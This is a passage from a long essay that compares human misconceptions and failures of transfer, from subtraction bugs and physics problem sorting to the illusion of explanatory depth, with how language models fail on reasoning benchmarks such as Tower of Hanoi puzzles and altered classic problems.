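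His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he admits that his analogies favour his side. He also acknowledges that instrumental mathematics is usually easier to learn, brings success sooner, and is often quicker and more reliable. Even people who know the reasons behind a rule therefore often apply it without thinking about them. So using a rule mechanically doesn't show that a person lacks understanding, and the same should apply to a language model.

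### Bugs in subtraction

The most detailed records of misused rules come from subtraction. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) drew on computer programs that had analysed thousands of students' work. Many of the wrong answers were systematic, meaning that a single faulty procedure could reproduce them. Brown and VanLehn call a precisely defined fault of this kind a bug. A student's bug predicts which problems she will get wrong and the digits of her wrong answers.

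A slip, by contrast, is something the student did not mean to do, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5. Experts make slips too, as VanLehn (1983) points out in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, so a teacher can learn little from a slip about what someone knows.

One of the bugs is Borrow-Across-Zero. A student with this bug does 305 − 117 as follows:

1. In the units column, 5 is smaller than 7, so she has to borrow. The next digit is 0, so she skips it and takes 1 from the 3, leaving 2. She then works out 15 − 7 = 8.
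2. In the tens column, the 0 is still there. It should have become a 9. Since 0 is smaller than 1, she borrows again from the hundreds, leaving 1, and works out 10 − 1 = 9.
3. In the hundreds column, 1 − 1 = 0, so her answer is 98. The right answer is 188.

The same student gets 315 − 117 right because she doesn't have to borrow from a zero. A teacher who set only problems like this would conclude that she could subtract.

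Brown and VanLehn explain such bugs by what students do when they get stuck. A student who never learned part of the procedure, or has forgotten it, may reach a step they can't carry out. The student usually improvises a repair and carries on, whereas a computer program would stop. Different repairs produce different bugs. The table gives the answers to 305 − 109 that several of these bugs produce.

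| What the student does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 196 |
| Can't take 1 from the zero, so skips that step | 206 |
| Can't take 1 from the zero, so takes it from the next digit | 106 |
| Changes the zero to 9 but takes nothing from the 3 | 296 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 204 |

Repairs may also explain why students often switch from one bug to another, sometimes in the middle of a test. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) suggests that a student may have the same incomplete procedure throughout but repair it differently each time she gets stuck. If she skips the step she is stuck on in one problem and moves it to the next digit in another, she will appear to have two bugs. Answers that look inconsistent could therefore come from one stable gap in a student's knowledge, which adds a possibility to the dispute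 over whether misconceptions are theories or pieces.

The theory has clear limits. The 1980 version generated 33 procedures: 21 bugs that students had, ten plausible but unobserved bugs, one correct procedure, and one that experts thought too absurd for any student to use. Later work brought the number of observed subtraction bugs to 76, so the theory accounted for only a minority of them. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs designed to diagnose these bugs could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have made only slips or kept changing their repairs, so a wrong answer does not necessarily come from a consistent rule.

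Subtraction bugs are therefore mixed evidence for Mancoridis and colleagues' premise that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. The bugs are structured, but 76 is a lot for one primary school topic, and researchers found 68 more in the addition of fractions. A well-chosen sum can separate several bugs at once, as 305 − 109 does in the table, but no single sum is likely to separate them all. A student who always borrows from the leftmost digit and a student with Borrow-Across-Zero would both answer 106 to 305 − 109. The sum 733 − 216 separates these two bugs because it contains no zero. A keystone set for subtraction would need many such sums, and asking a child to explain borrowing would be a poor substitute.

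### Learning from examples

Some children borrow from the leftmost digit when they subtract, though nobody teaches them to. Brown and VanLehn suggest that they learn this from practising borrowing only on two-digit numbers, where the leftmost digit is always the right one to borrow from. The rule fits every example the child has seen, but it fails on 733 − 216, where she takes 1 from the 7 instead of the 3 and gets 427 (the right answer is 517).

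VanLehn argues that children learn most of their arithmetic by generalising from worked examples, and that the teacher's explanation mainly directs their attention to the relevant features. He also assumes that they learn the steps of a procedure without learning what each step is for. If he is right, a child could listen to an explanation of borrowing, repeat it accurately, and still subtract by a different rule that she had picked up from the examples. She would have learned the explanation and the rule from different sources, so the two would not have to agree.

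VanLehn argues that learning from examples predicts the observed bugs better than learning from explanations. He concedes that the example-based theory is a mediocre account of any particular moment in a classroom, since children sometimes grasp a new point without an example. The data on bugs also consist of written sums, so we can't tell from them how many children could have explained borrowing correctly.

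### Six students for every professor

Adults make similar errors in algebra. If a university has six times as many students as professors, the correct equation is S = 6P, where S is the number of students and P the number of professors. At least one in three college students is likely to reverse this kind of equation, for example by writing P = 6S, according to *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation* (1983).

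John Clement, who published the coin question, thought that students who make this error picture a group of six students next to one professor. They write 6S = P, using S as a label for "students" and not as a number. This explains why the wrong equation looks natural. However, people also write reversed equations for sentences such as "y is 8 times z", which contain nothing to picture, so the mental picture can't be the whole explanation.

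The 1983 paper used six studies to look for the causes. The main causes included haste, not thinking to check the equation, and not basing it on meaning. Haste is a performance failure, and a student who checked her equation could find the error herself. With 10 professors there should be 60 students, but putting those numbers into P = 6S gives 10 = 360. Not basing the equation on meaning is closer to what Skemp had in mind. The same wrong equation can therefore come from a student who would correct it in seconds or from one who wouldn't know how to check it.

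### Do models make sense of word problems?

Language models are now excellent at solving word problems but seem to do so without making sense of them, according to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review of the research from the perspective of mathematics education. The review attributes this to the models' architecture and training, and adds that students are also very good at solving word problems without making sense of them. In Skemp's terms, the models would have highly developed instrumental understanding.

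This may well be true, but right answers can't establish it, just as an observer can't tell Skemp's two walkers apart. A model's training doesn't settle the question either, because children in VanLehn's account also learn from examples, and some of them end up with the correct procedure. Testing the claim requires problems on which a routine and an understanding of the situation lead to different answers, such as the one about the field measured in centimetres and yards. Changing a problem's wording or adding irrelevant details can do the same, and the next section covers experiments that use these changes.

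The problems should also be new, because old ones such as the students-and-professors question carry the same risk of contamination as the Force Concept Inventory.

### Carrying out a long procedure

Tests of long procedures have caused more controversy. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles that they could make larger, for example by adding discs or blocks. They compared reasoning models with standard ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They conclude that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds of model run into "the same fundamental limitations".

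The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with discs, shows why this conclusion is disputed. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The algorithm is short. The solver moves all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same algorithm to move the smaller stacks. But n discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

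Suppose that a solver knows this algorithm perfectly but slips on a small share e of the moves, at random, and never corrects a slip. The chance of a perfect solution is then

P(all moves right) = (1 − e)^(2ⁿ − 1)

The table shows this chance for a solver who gets 99% of single moves right and for one who gets 99.9% right.

| Discs | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
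| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Both solvers know exactly what to do, yet both fail on large puzzles. The calculation is the same whether the solver worked out the algorithm or was given it, because all the errors occur while carrying it out. A fall to zero on large puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason. However, the calculation doesn't show that slips caused the models' failures. If a model went wrong within the first few moves of a puzzle with a short solution, rare slips would be an unlikely cause.

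People usually have a better chance than the table implies because they notice and undo some of their slips. With real discs, they can also always see the position, whereas a model that lists its moves as text has to keep track of where every disc is. If people had to solve the puzzle on paper, with no discs and no chance to go back, their results would probably look more like the models'.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues, among other objections, that the test mistakes limits on answer length for failures of reasoning. At ten tokens per move, a complete solution for 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens. A model that stopped early for lack of room would get the same score as one that didn't know how to continue. This is a serious objection for the longest solutions, but it can't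 explain failures on puzzles whose solutions fit easily.

The reply also says that researchers should check that their puzzles can be solved. If a puzzle is impossible, an automatic scorer marks every answer wrong, even a correct statement that there is no solution. Researchers should clearly drop such items. But every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, so this objection doesn't affect the results for that puzzle.

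Another objection is that the length of a solution is a poor guide to difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought about each one, while another puzzle might have a short solution that is hard to find. Adding discs mainly tests whether a solver can keep going without a mistake. This ability matters for a model that has to carry out long tasks, but it is different from working out what to do.

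Finally, the reply recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that produces all the moves, so that a test can separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. A correct program would be better evidence that the model knows the algorithm than a list of moves with one error. But a model that writes a correct program and then can't follow the same steps itself still has a knowing–doing gap, much like the models that explained how to compare decimals and then compared them wrongly. The objection is a strong argument against the claim that such a model can't reason, but a much weaker one against the claim that it doesn't reliably do what it knows how to do.

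Running a model on the same puzzle several times could help show whether it has a bug or is making slips. A model with a bug should make the same wrong move each time it meets the same situation, and a faulty procedure should be able to reproduce its whole answer. Slips should fall in different places on different runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that errors vary more between attempts the longer the models reason, which favours slips but doesn't settle the matter for these puzzles. Checking each move or running the algorithm as a program would catch slips, but a model with a bug might check its work by the same faulty procedure and approve it. R1 and V3 are old models, so the puzzle size at which they failed is a poor guide to where current models would fail.

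## Why do learners and models miss the principle a problem calls for?

A student can know a physics principle and still not see that a problem calls for it, because physics problems rarely come with a label as clear as the minus sign in a subtraction problem. *Teaching and assessing reasoning and deductive logic in an introductory physics course*, a talk by physics professors, describes students who state a concept correctly and then immediately give an answer that contradicts it. The speakers thought these students had the necessary knowledge but struggled to use it, partly because irrelevant details distracted them.

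Psychologists distinguish a problem's surface features, which are its objects and wording, from its deep feature, which is the principle that solves it. Much of the research on this topic is about whether people notice the surface features or the deep feature.

### Sorting problems by how to solve them

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight advanced PhD students in physics with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without pencil and paper, each person sorted 24 textbook problems, on separate cards, into groups based on how they would solve them. When they sorted the cards again, the new groups closely matched the first, so they weren't grouping the problems at random.

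Both sets of students made between eight and nine groups on average, but they put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the PhD students put one of those inclined-plane problems with a spring problem, because conservation of energy solves both. The table shows the four largest categories for each set. Each column is out of 192 because eight people each sorted 24 problems.

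| PhD students' categories | Problems | Undergraduates' categories | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 36 | Angular motion | 39 |
| Energy principles | 33 | Springs | 17 |
| Momentum principles | 30 | Inclined planes | 15 |
| Angular motion | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 11 |

In a second study, Chi and colleagues used 20 problems that paired the same kinds of object with different principles. The paper shows how four people grouped them. A novice sorted almost entirely by the objects. Two problems mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum, and he labelled both "Conservation of Energy". A fourth-year physics student sorted by a mix of principles and objects, while a graduate student departed from the intended principles on four problems and a professor on one. One person at each level is thin evidence, but the novice made the mistakes that someone relying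 on surface features would make.

### Two pairs of problems

Two problems from the second study differ only in the final question. In both, a man of mass M₁ lowers himself to the ground from a height X by holding a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block of mass M₂. The solver must find the tension in the rope in one problem and the man's speed when he lands in the other.

The first calls for Newton's second law, applied to the man and to the block. If T is the tension and a is the acceleration they share, then

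M₁g − T = M₁a

T − M₂g = M₂a

and eliminating a gives T = 2M₁M₂g/(M₁ + M₂). The second problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy. The man loses M₁gX of potential energy, the block gains M₂gX, and the difference becomes energy of motion:

(M₁ − M₂)gX = ½(M₁ + M₂)v²

The novice put both problems in a group he described as "Always a block of some mass hanging down", but the professor separated them. A student could also find the speed by working out the acceleration first. Chi and colleagues accept that some of their problems have two solutions, and they classified these by the simpler one.

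The spring and the inclined plane are the opposite case. In a simplified version, one block slides from rest down a frictionless slope of height h, and a compressed spring pushes another block along a frictionless table. Both problems ask for the block's final speed:

slope: mgh = ½mv²

spring: ½kx² = ½mv²

k is the stiffness of the spring and x is how far it is compressed. In both cases, stored energy becomes energy of motion. A 1-kilogram block at the top of a slope 20 centimetres high has 1.96 joules of stored energy. A spring with a stiffness of 392 newtons per metre, compressed by 10 centimetres, stores the same amount. If the spring pushes a block of the same mass, both blocks end up moving at just under 2 metres per second, although nothing in the two pictures suggests this.

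### Knowing when to use a law

Beginners seem to notice the important words in a problem. Chi and colleagues had eight novices and eight experts circle the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had circled too. But the experts inferred different things from those words. When two physicists explained how they would approach each problem, they mentioned features the text did not state, such as a "before and after" situation with no outside force, which points to conservation of momentum. Two novices with A grades in mechanics mostly mentioned things such as friction, gravity and pulleys.

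Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to talk about topics such as inclined planes. One novice described the angle, the mass of the block and the friction in detail, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. The experts linked principles to the conditions for using them. One would use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane was smooth. The novice knew the law's name, and perhaps could have stated the law, but did not link it to the situations that call for it. Skemp's pupil, who used the rule for multiplying decimals to divide them, had a similar problem. This suggests one way someone can pass a statement task and fail the matching application task, although Chi and colleagues' evidence comes from only four people.

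### How different are beginners from experts?

In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2016) repeated the sorting experiment on a much larger scale, with 403 students in three introductory classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Each person sorted 25 mechanics problems on paper. Mason and Singh counted a category as good if it reflected the physics principles needed for the solution, and they checked their standards with three professors.

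On the same problems, students in a calculus-based course put 34.4% in good categories on average, and students in an algebra-based course put 18.7%. Students within each course varied widely. Many in the calculus-based course did as well as some of the graduate students, whose performance was closer to that of the calculus-based students than to that of the professors. Mason and Singh therefore object to calling all beginners novices and all graduate students experts, as the 1981 study did.

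Mason and Singh's beginners also did better than the eight undergraduates in the original 1981 study. None of those eight used Newton's second law as a category, and half used ramps. In an algebra-based class, 18% of students used Newton's second law and only 19% used ramps for the seven original problems Mason and Singh could recover. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the other problems were different. Still, eight volunteers were clearly too few to show what beginners in general do. The new results don't overturn the original finding, since even the calculus-based students failed to put about two-thirds of the problems in good categories.

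Some of these failures may not reflect ignorance. One student put a problem under "friction" although he knew that Newton's laws would solve it, because he found "force" too vague a label. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts mostly judged the similarity of problems by their deep structure, but that similar surface features clearly made even their judgments worse.

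### The tumour and the fortress

Transfer, the use of something learned in one setting in a different one, also requires noticing the deep feature of the new problem. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied transfer with a puzzle called the radiation problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so they are strong only where they meet.

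Before seeing this problem, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the paths through the body. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays destroy the tissue around them.

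When Gick and Holyoak told participants to use the story, 76% proposed the intended solution or part of it, compared with 8% of people who had not read a story. A story with a similar solution but a less similar problem helped 49%.

In another experiment, participants had to solve the general's problem themselves before they tried the doctor's, and Gick and Holyoak told them that the first might help with the second. Twenty-two of the 45 thought of splitting the army, but only nine of these then suggested splitting the rays. So even people who had just invented the solution, and had been told it might help, often failed to use it. Some transferred a bad idea instead. Of the 24 people who had suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, ten suggested spreading the radiation over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

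### What a hint reveals

Gick (1983) points out that people in realistic situations often have to notice an analogy before they can benefit from it. Telling them to use a story removes that step. Gick and Holyoak tested this by having participants memorise the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall. Twelve participants then got a hint that one of the stories might help with the radiation problem, and 11 of them solved it. The success rate was much lower without the hint.

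Pedone (2001) gives approximate figures for Gick and Holyoak's experiments:

| Condition | Solved the radiation problem |
|---|---|
| No story | 10% |
| Fortress story, no hint | 30% |
| Fortress story, after the hint | 80% |

The story raised the success rate by 20 points when people had to notice its relevance themselves, and by 70 points when the hint pointed them to it. About 50 of those 70 points therefore depended on the hint.

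Most of the people who failed at first had the knowledge they needed but didn't retrieve it. The hint contained no part of the solution, so those who succeeded after it must have remembered enough of the story to work the solution out. The 20% who still failed may have forgotten the story or been unable to match its parts to the problem. Extra time to think may explain some of the successes after the hint, but it can't be the main explanation, because the 11 out of 12 had the hint from the start.

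The same method could divide a conditional gap into failures that disappear with a hint and failures that remain, which would make it a useful control when comparing people and models.

Stating the principle helped much less than giving the hint. In experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983, people rarely used the principle spontaneously, even when the experimenters had stated it or shown them a diagram of it. Reading two stories with the same solution led to reliable transfer in one experiment. However, later research found only weak transfer when six minutes passed between the stories and the problem, and none when the context also changed.

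Surface features probably explain much of this failure. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use earlier examples as guides, but that people are much less likely to apply a solution unprompted when the problems come from different fields and look different. A problem about a tumour is more likely to remind someone of other medical problems than of a problem about a fortress, even if the fortress problem is more useful for solving it.

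### Does learning logic help?

Logic is a natural place to look for transfer because its rules apply to any subject. A common test is the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

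Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, found that people did better when the task made them think about permission, even if they had no experience of the situation. For example, a rule might require anyone who enters an archive to have a blue badge. It is fairly obvious that a guard should check the people in the archive and those without a blue badge, yet the logic is the same as with the cards.

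*ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998) recounts that Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver suggested in 1986 teaching logic differently in light of such findings, and that their work later drew criticism. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, teaching people general rules about things like permissions and obligations improved their reasoning for at least a week or two, while teaching them formal rules of logic made no difference, even immediately afterwards.

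This looks like the radiation problem, but the researchers explain it differently. They think people typically don't reason with formal rules at all. If so, a hint to "use the rule from the logic lesson" might not help much, whereas a hint to use the fortress story helped most people.

Other studies are more favourable to formal teaching. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) reports significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett complain that psychologists had rejected, on rather scant evidence, the idea that abstract rules can improve everyday reasoning. They found large effects of graduate training in psychology and medicine. Abstract teaching can evidently transfer, so the failure of one kind of logic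 lesson is not good evidence that all kinds fail.

### Can a model see past the surface?

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave a version of the sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The original cards were no longer available, so he used 60 questions from two of his own final exams. The model's categories included forces and Newton's laws, energy and work, circuits, and optics. Kortemeyer concluded that the result was "not novice-like".

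This is weak evidence that the model sorted the questions by principle rather than by surface features. The exams covered a year of physics, so the objects in a question often reveal its topic. A student could put every question about lenses under optics without knowing how to solve any of them. The model's optics group also combined lenses with polarisation, which require different equations. The 20 problems that Chi and colleagues designed for their second study would be a much better test. Kortemeyer reports only one sort, and no students sorted the same questions.

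His elevator problem is more revealing. A woman of 60 kilograms stands on a scale in an elevator that weighs 815 kilograms with the scale, and the cable pulls upwards with a force of 9,410 newtons. The problem asks what the scale reads on Earth, what it would read on the Moon with the same tension in the cable, and what it would read on Earth for a toddler of 12 kilograms. If T is the tension, m is the person's mass and M is the total mass, the acceleration is T/M − g, and the scale reads

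N = m(g + a) = mT/M

Gravity cancels out, so the reading is 645 newtons on both the Earth and the Moon. The toddler has a fifth of the woman's mass, but the reading is 137 newtons rather than a fifth of 645, or 129, because the total mass is smaller too. GPT-5 Thinking accounted for both effects. However, Kortemeyer had published the problem about a decade earlier, so it may have been in the model's training data.

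### Analogies in models

Holyoak later worked on a similar study of a language model, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Given the radiation problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. This was sensible, since doctors treat some cancers this way, but it was not the intended solution. GPT-3 found the intended solution when it was also given the fortress story, but went back to the injection when irrelevant stories were added.

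The people in the 1980 experiment had to recall the story. GPT-3 had the story in its prompt and still did not use it, so its failure can't have been one of memory in the same sense. The paper describes this part of the study as preliminary and qualitative, and GPT-3 is now a very old model, so the result shows only that a model can fail in a way that resembles the human failure.

*KLEAR*, a more recent Korean benchmark, gave models the knowledge they needed in the prompt. This helps both a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but did not retrieve it, so an improvement doesn't show which problem the model had. Researchers can find out by giving a hint that points to the knowledge without stating it, since this should help only a model that already has the knowledge.

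Another approach is to use a counterfactual task, which changes a familiar assumption to test whether the solver can still use the same rule. In the usual alphabet, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", because the last letter moves one place forward. A tester can shuffle the alphabet and ask for the same change in the new order. Lewis and Mitchell used counterfactual tasks in 2024 to evaluate the generality of models' analogical reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that evidence from such tasks supports their own claim that analogical reasoning has emerged in models. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) cites both papers.

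A solver that gets a problem wrong on a shuffled alphabet may lack the general rule, or may have it but lose track of the unfamiliar letter order. Asking only which letter comes next in the new alphabet would help distinguish these explanations in both people and models.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

A solver can also miss the right principle because a problem looks too familiar. In one common puzzle, a wolf, a goat and a cabbage have to be ferried across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If a tester makes the boat big enough for all three, someone who recites the usual answer will make seven crossings when one is enough.

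*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a set of simple problems in Chinese that look like classic problems but have subtly different conditions. With these changes, the performance of leading models of the time fell by more than 50%. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt did not fix this. The paper concludes that the models were reciting solutions instead of reasoning.

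That explanation is plausible, but a model might also notice the change and take it for a typo. The paper acknowledges this difficulty when it expresses hope for a remedy that would not make models too strict about typos. A person reading about the enlarged boat might well assume a typo too. Asking the solver to restate the conditions before answering would show whether it had noticed the change.

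Human experts sometimes recite as well. Mason and Singh describe an earlier study in which many of the physics professors questioned at Berkeley said that a pendulum's weight has no acceleration at the lowest point of its swing. This is true of a block on a spring at the middle of its motion, because no net force acts on it there. But the pendulum's weight is moving along a circle, so it must be accelerating towards the pivot. Mason and Singh think such errors happen when professors rely on ready-made knowledge about a class of problems instead of reasoning about the case in front of them.

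The professors knew the relevant physics. In Mason and Singh's study, some who had put problems in the wrong category corrected themselves when asked to reconsider or to outline a solution. The models in *Recitation over Reasoning* did not recover as easily, but the comparison is unfair to them because the professors got a second look at particular problems, while the models got general instructions or examples. A fairer test would give professors and models the same altered problems and the same request to reconsider.

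## How well do people and models know the limits of their explanations?

The physics professors who misjudged the pendulum had the knowledge they needed but did not use it. People can also believe they have knowledge that they lack. In one such error, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

Overestimating how well one can explain something is a different gap from failing to apply a principle one can state. Someone who thinks she can explain a lock, and then can't, has failed the statement task, so she would not count towards the conditional gap. The two gaps can occur together, though. A student who can recite Newton's third law may assume from this that she understands it, and so see no reason to check her answer about the truck.

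### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The training used a crossbow, with sample explanations to show what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 meant, according to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describe the remaining steps:

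1. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next, and rated their understanding again.
3. They answered a diagnostic question about the item, which experts considered central to understanding it, and gave another rating. For a lock, such a question might ask why the wrong key won't turn.
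4. They read a short expert explanation and gave a final rating.

For the final rating, participants judged how much they had known at the start, so what they had just learned from the expert could not raise it.

Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly at each step, and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. The ratings fell much less, or not at all, for facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as baking a cake, and stories such as film plots. General overconfidence can't explain the result, since it should have affected those ratings too.

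Other researchers have found the illusion repeatedly. Mills and Keil (2004) found it for devices in second- and fourth-grade children. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

### Why devices and not cakes?

Ylikoski lists four reasons Keil suggested for why people overestimate how well they can explain things. People may confuse what they can see in an object with what they know without looking at it. They may understand one level of a mechanism, such as what brakes do, and assume they also understand the brake pads and brake lines. An explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard to tell whether one could finish it. And people rarely explain things, so they have little experience of failing to.

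The last two causes would account for the difference between devices and procedures. A recipe has a last step, and someone who has baked a cake knows how it turned out. Similarly, a student can easily test whether she remembers the wording of a law, but she has no equally simple test of whether she could explain it.

People may also answer an easier question than the one the experimenter intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a participant asked how well she understands a can opener may partly be rating how well she can use it.

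Another explanation, which Wilson calls popular, is that people fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's. In one experiment she cites, participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher after reading that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI could strengthen the illusion in the same way.

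### Bicycles that can't steer

The fall in ratings measures a change in what people think they know. Lawson's 2006 study, which Wilson counts as confirming the illusion, also tested what people actually knew. Participants added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. They then chose the correct picture of each part from four alternatives, which showed whether their mistakes came only from drawing badly. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work before and after these tasks.

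| Group | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 94 non-experts, told that the test was about function | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The most common drawing error was a misplaced chain. People usually ran it around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Nearly all of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride, so using a bicycle had not required them to know where the chain went. People made fewer errors when they could see a real bicycle, but they still made some. This fits Keil's suggestion that people overlook how much information they get from looking at the object.

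About half of the non-experts drew a bicycle with a serious fault, yet their average rating fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Nobody had shown them the right answers, and a person who sees nothing wrong with a chain around both wheels has no reason to lower her rating. A fall in ratings therefore shows how much of their ignorance people have noticed, which may be much less than all of it. The diagnostic question and expert account in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure help people notice more.

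### What makes the ratings fall?

Explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) had participants explain one item and then rate their understanding of it and of five items they had not explained. Ratings fell for both the explained and the unexplained items. The usual interpretation, that people find gaps when they try to explain a device and so lower their rating for that device, covers only the explained item. According to Wilson's account of the study, participants who only copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, although by less.

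In Wilson's own first experiment, participants explained six devices and then re-rated their understanding of twelve. Ratings dropped more for the six they had not explained, the opposite of what she had expected. Perhaps explaining a device reminds people of what they do know about it as well as what they don't. Either way, people seem to conclude something more general than that they can't explain a particular device, such as that their standards were too lax.

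Regression to the mean is a more sceptical explanation for the drop in ratings, but it can't easily explain a drop for items that the experimenters chose beforehand, or why the drop is larger for devices than for procedures. If ratings contain random error, people who gave a very high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, and people who gave a very low rating will tend to give a higher one, so the average should stay about the same. Regression could lower the average if experimenters picked the items that people had rated highly.

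Some of the correction also seems to last. When Wilson repeated the procedure a week later, part of the effect remained, both for the devices people had explained and for new ones. Explaining devices then lowered the ratings again, by more than the first time.

### Political policies

In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach and colleagues tested for the illusion in people's understanding of policies. After being asked to explain in detail how complex policies would work, participants rated their understanding lower and expressed more moderate attitudes. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not have these effects. The finding was appealing because it suggested that polarisation could be reduced simply by asking people how a policy works, rather than why they support it.

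The effect on attitudes has not replicated well. FORRT's entry on *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* in a database of replications lists two later papers, both recorded as failed replications. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three replications with 1,054 participants in total. Explaining policies again lowered people's ratings of their understanding but had no statistically significant effect on how extreme their positions were. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people took more extreme positions when they explained their understanding of a policy.

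The original team replied that it found the effect three times and that the political climate may have changed since 2012. That is possible, but the replications were larger and give little reason to expect the remedy to work now. The replications are not evidence against the illusion itself, since Crawford and Ruscio's participants showed it. People can learn that they don't understand a policy and keep the same view of it, perhaps because the view never depended on understanding it.

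### Does an explanation predict a model's other answers?

A language model can also fail to behave as its explanation implies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes a way to check this by using the explanation to predict the model's other answers. A model M answers a question x and explains its answer. An observer reads both and makes a prediction, h(x′), of M's answer to a new question x′. The test excludes x′ if the explanation gives the observer no basis for a prediction.

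An explanation is precise if the predictions match the model's behaviour:

precision = share of predictable questions x′ for which h(x′) = M(x′)

An explanation is general if it supports predictions about new and varied questions. Suppose a model answers that a truck and a car exert equal forces in a collision, and explains that this is true of any two interacting objects. An observer would predict the same answer for a car pushing a broken-down truck or a horse pulling a cart. If the explanation allows predictions about eight of ten new questions, and the model answers six of those eight as predicted, the explanation's precision is 75%. ChatGPT in early 2023 would have done badly on precision, since in Kortemeyer's test it got the collision right but not some similar questions.

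An explanation can be precise without being true. Someone who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and writes all of hers that way, can give a false but perfectly precise explanation. Precision is therefore useful alongside the conditional gap, because it can distinguish a model that follows a wrong rule from one that doesn't follow its stated rule.

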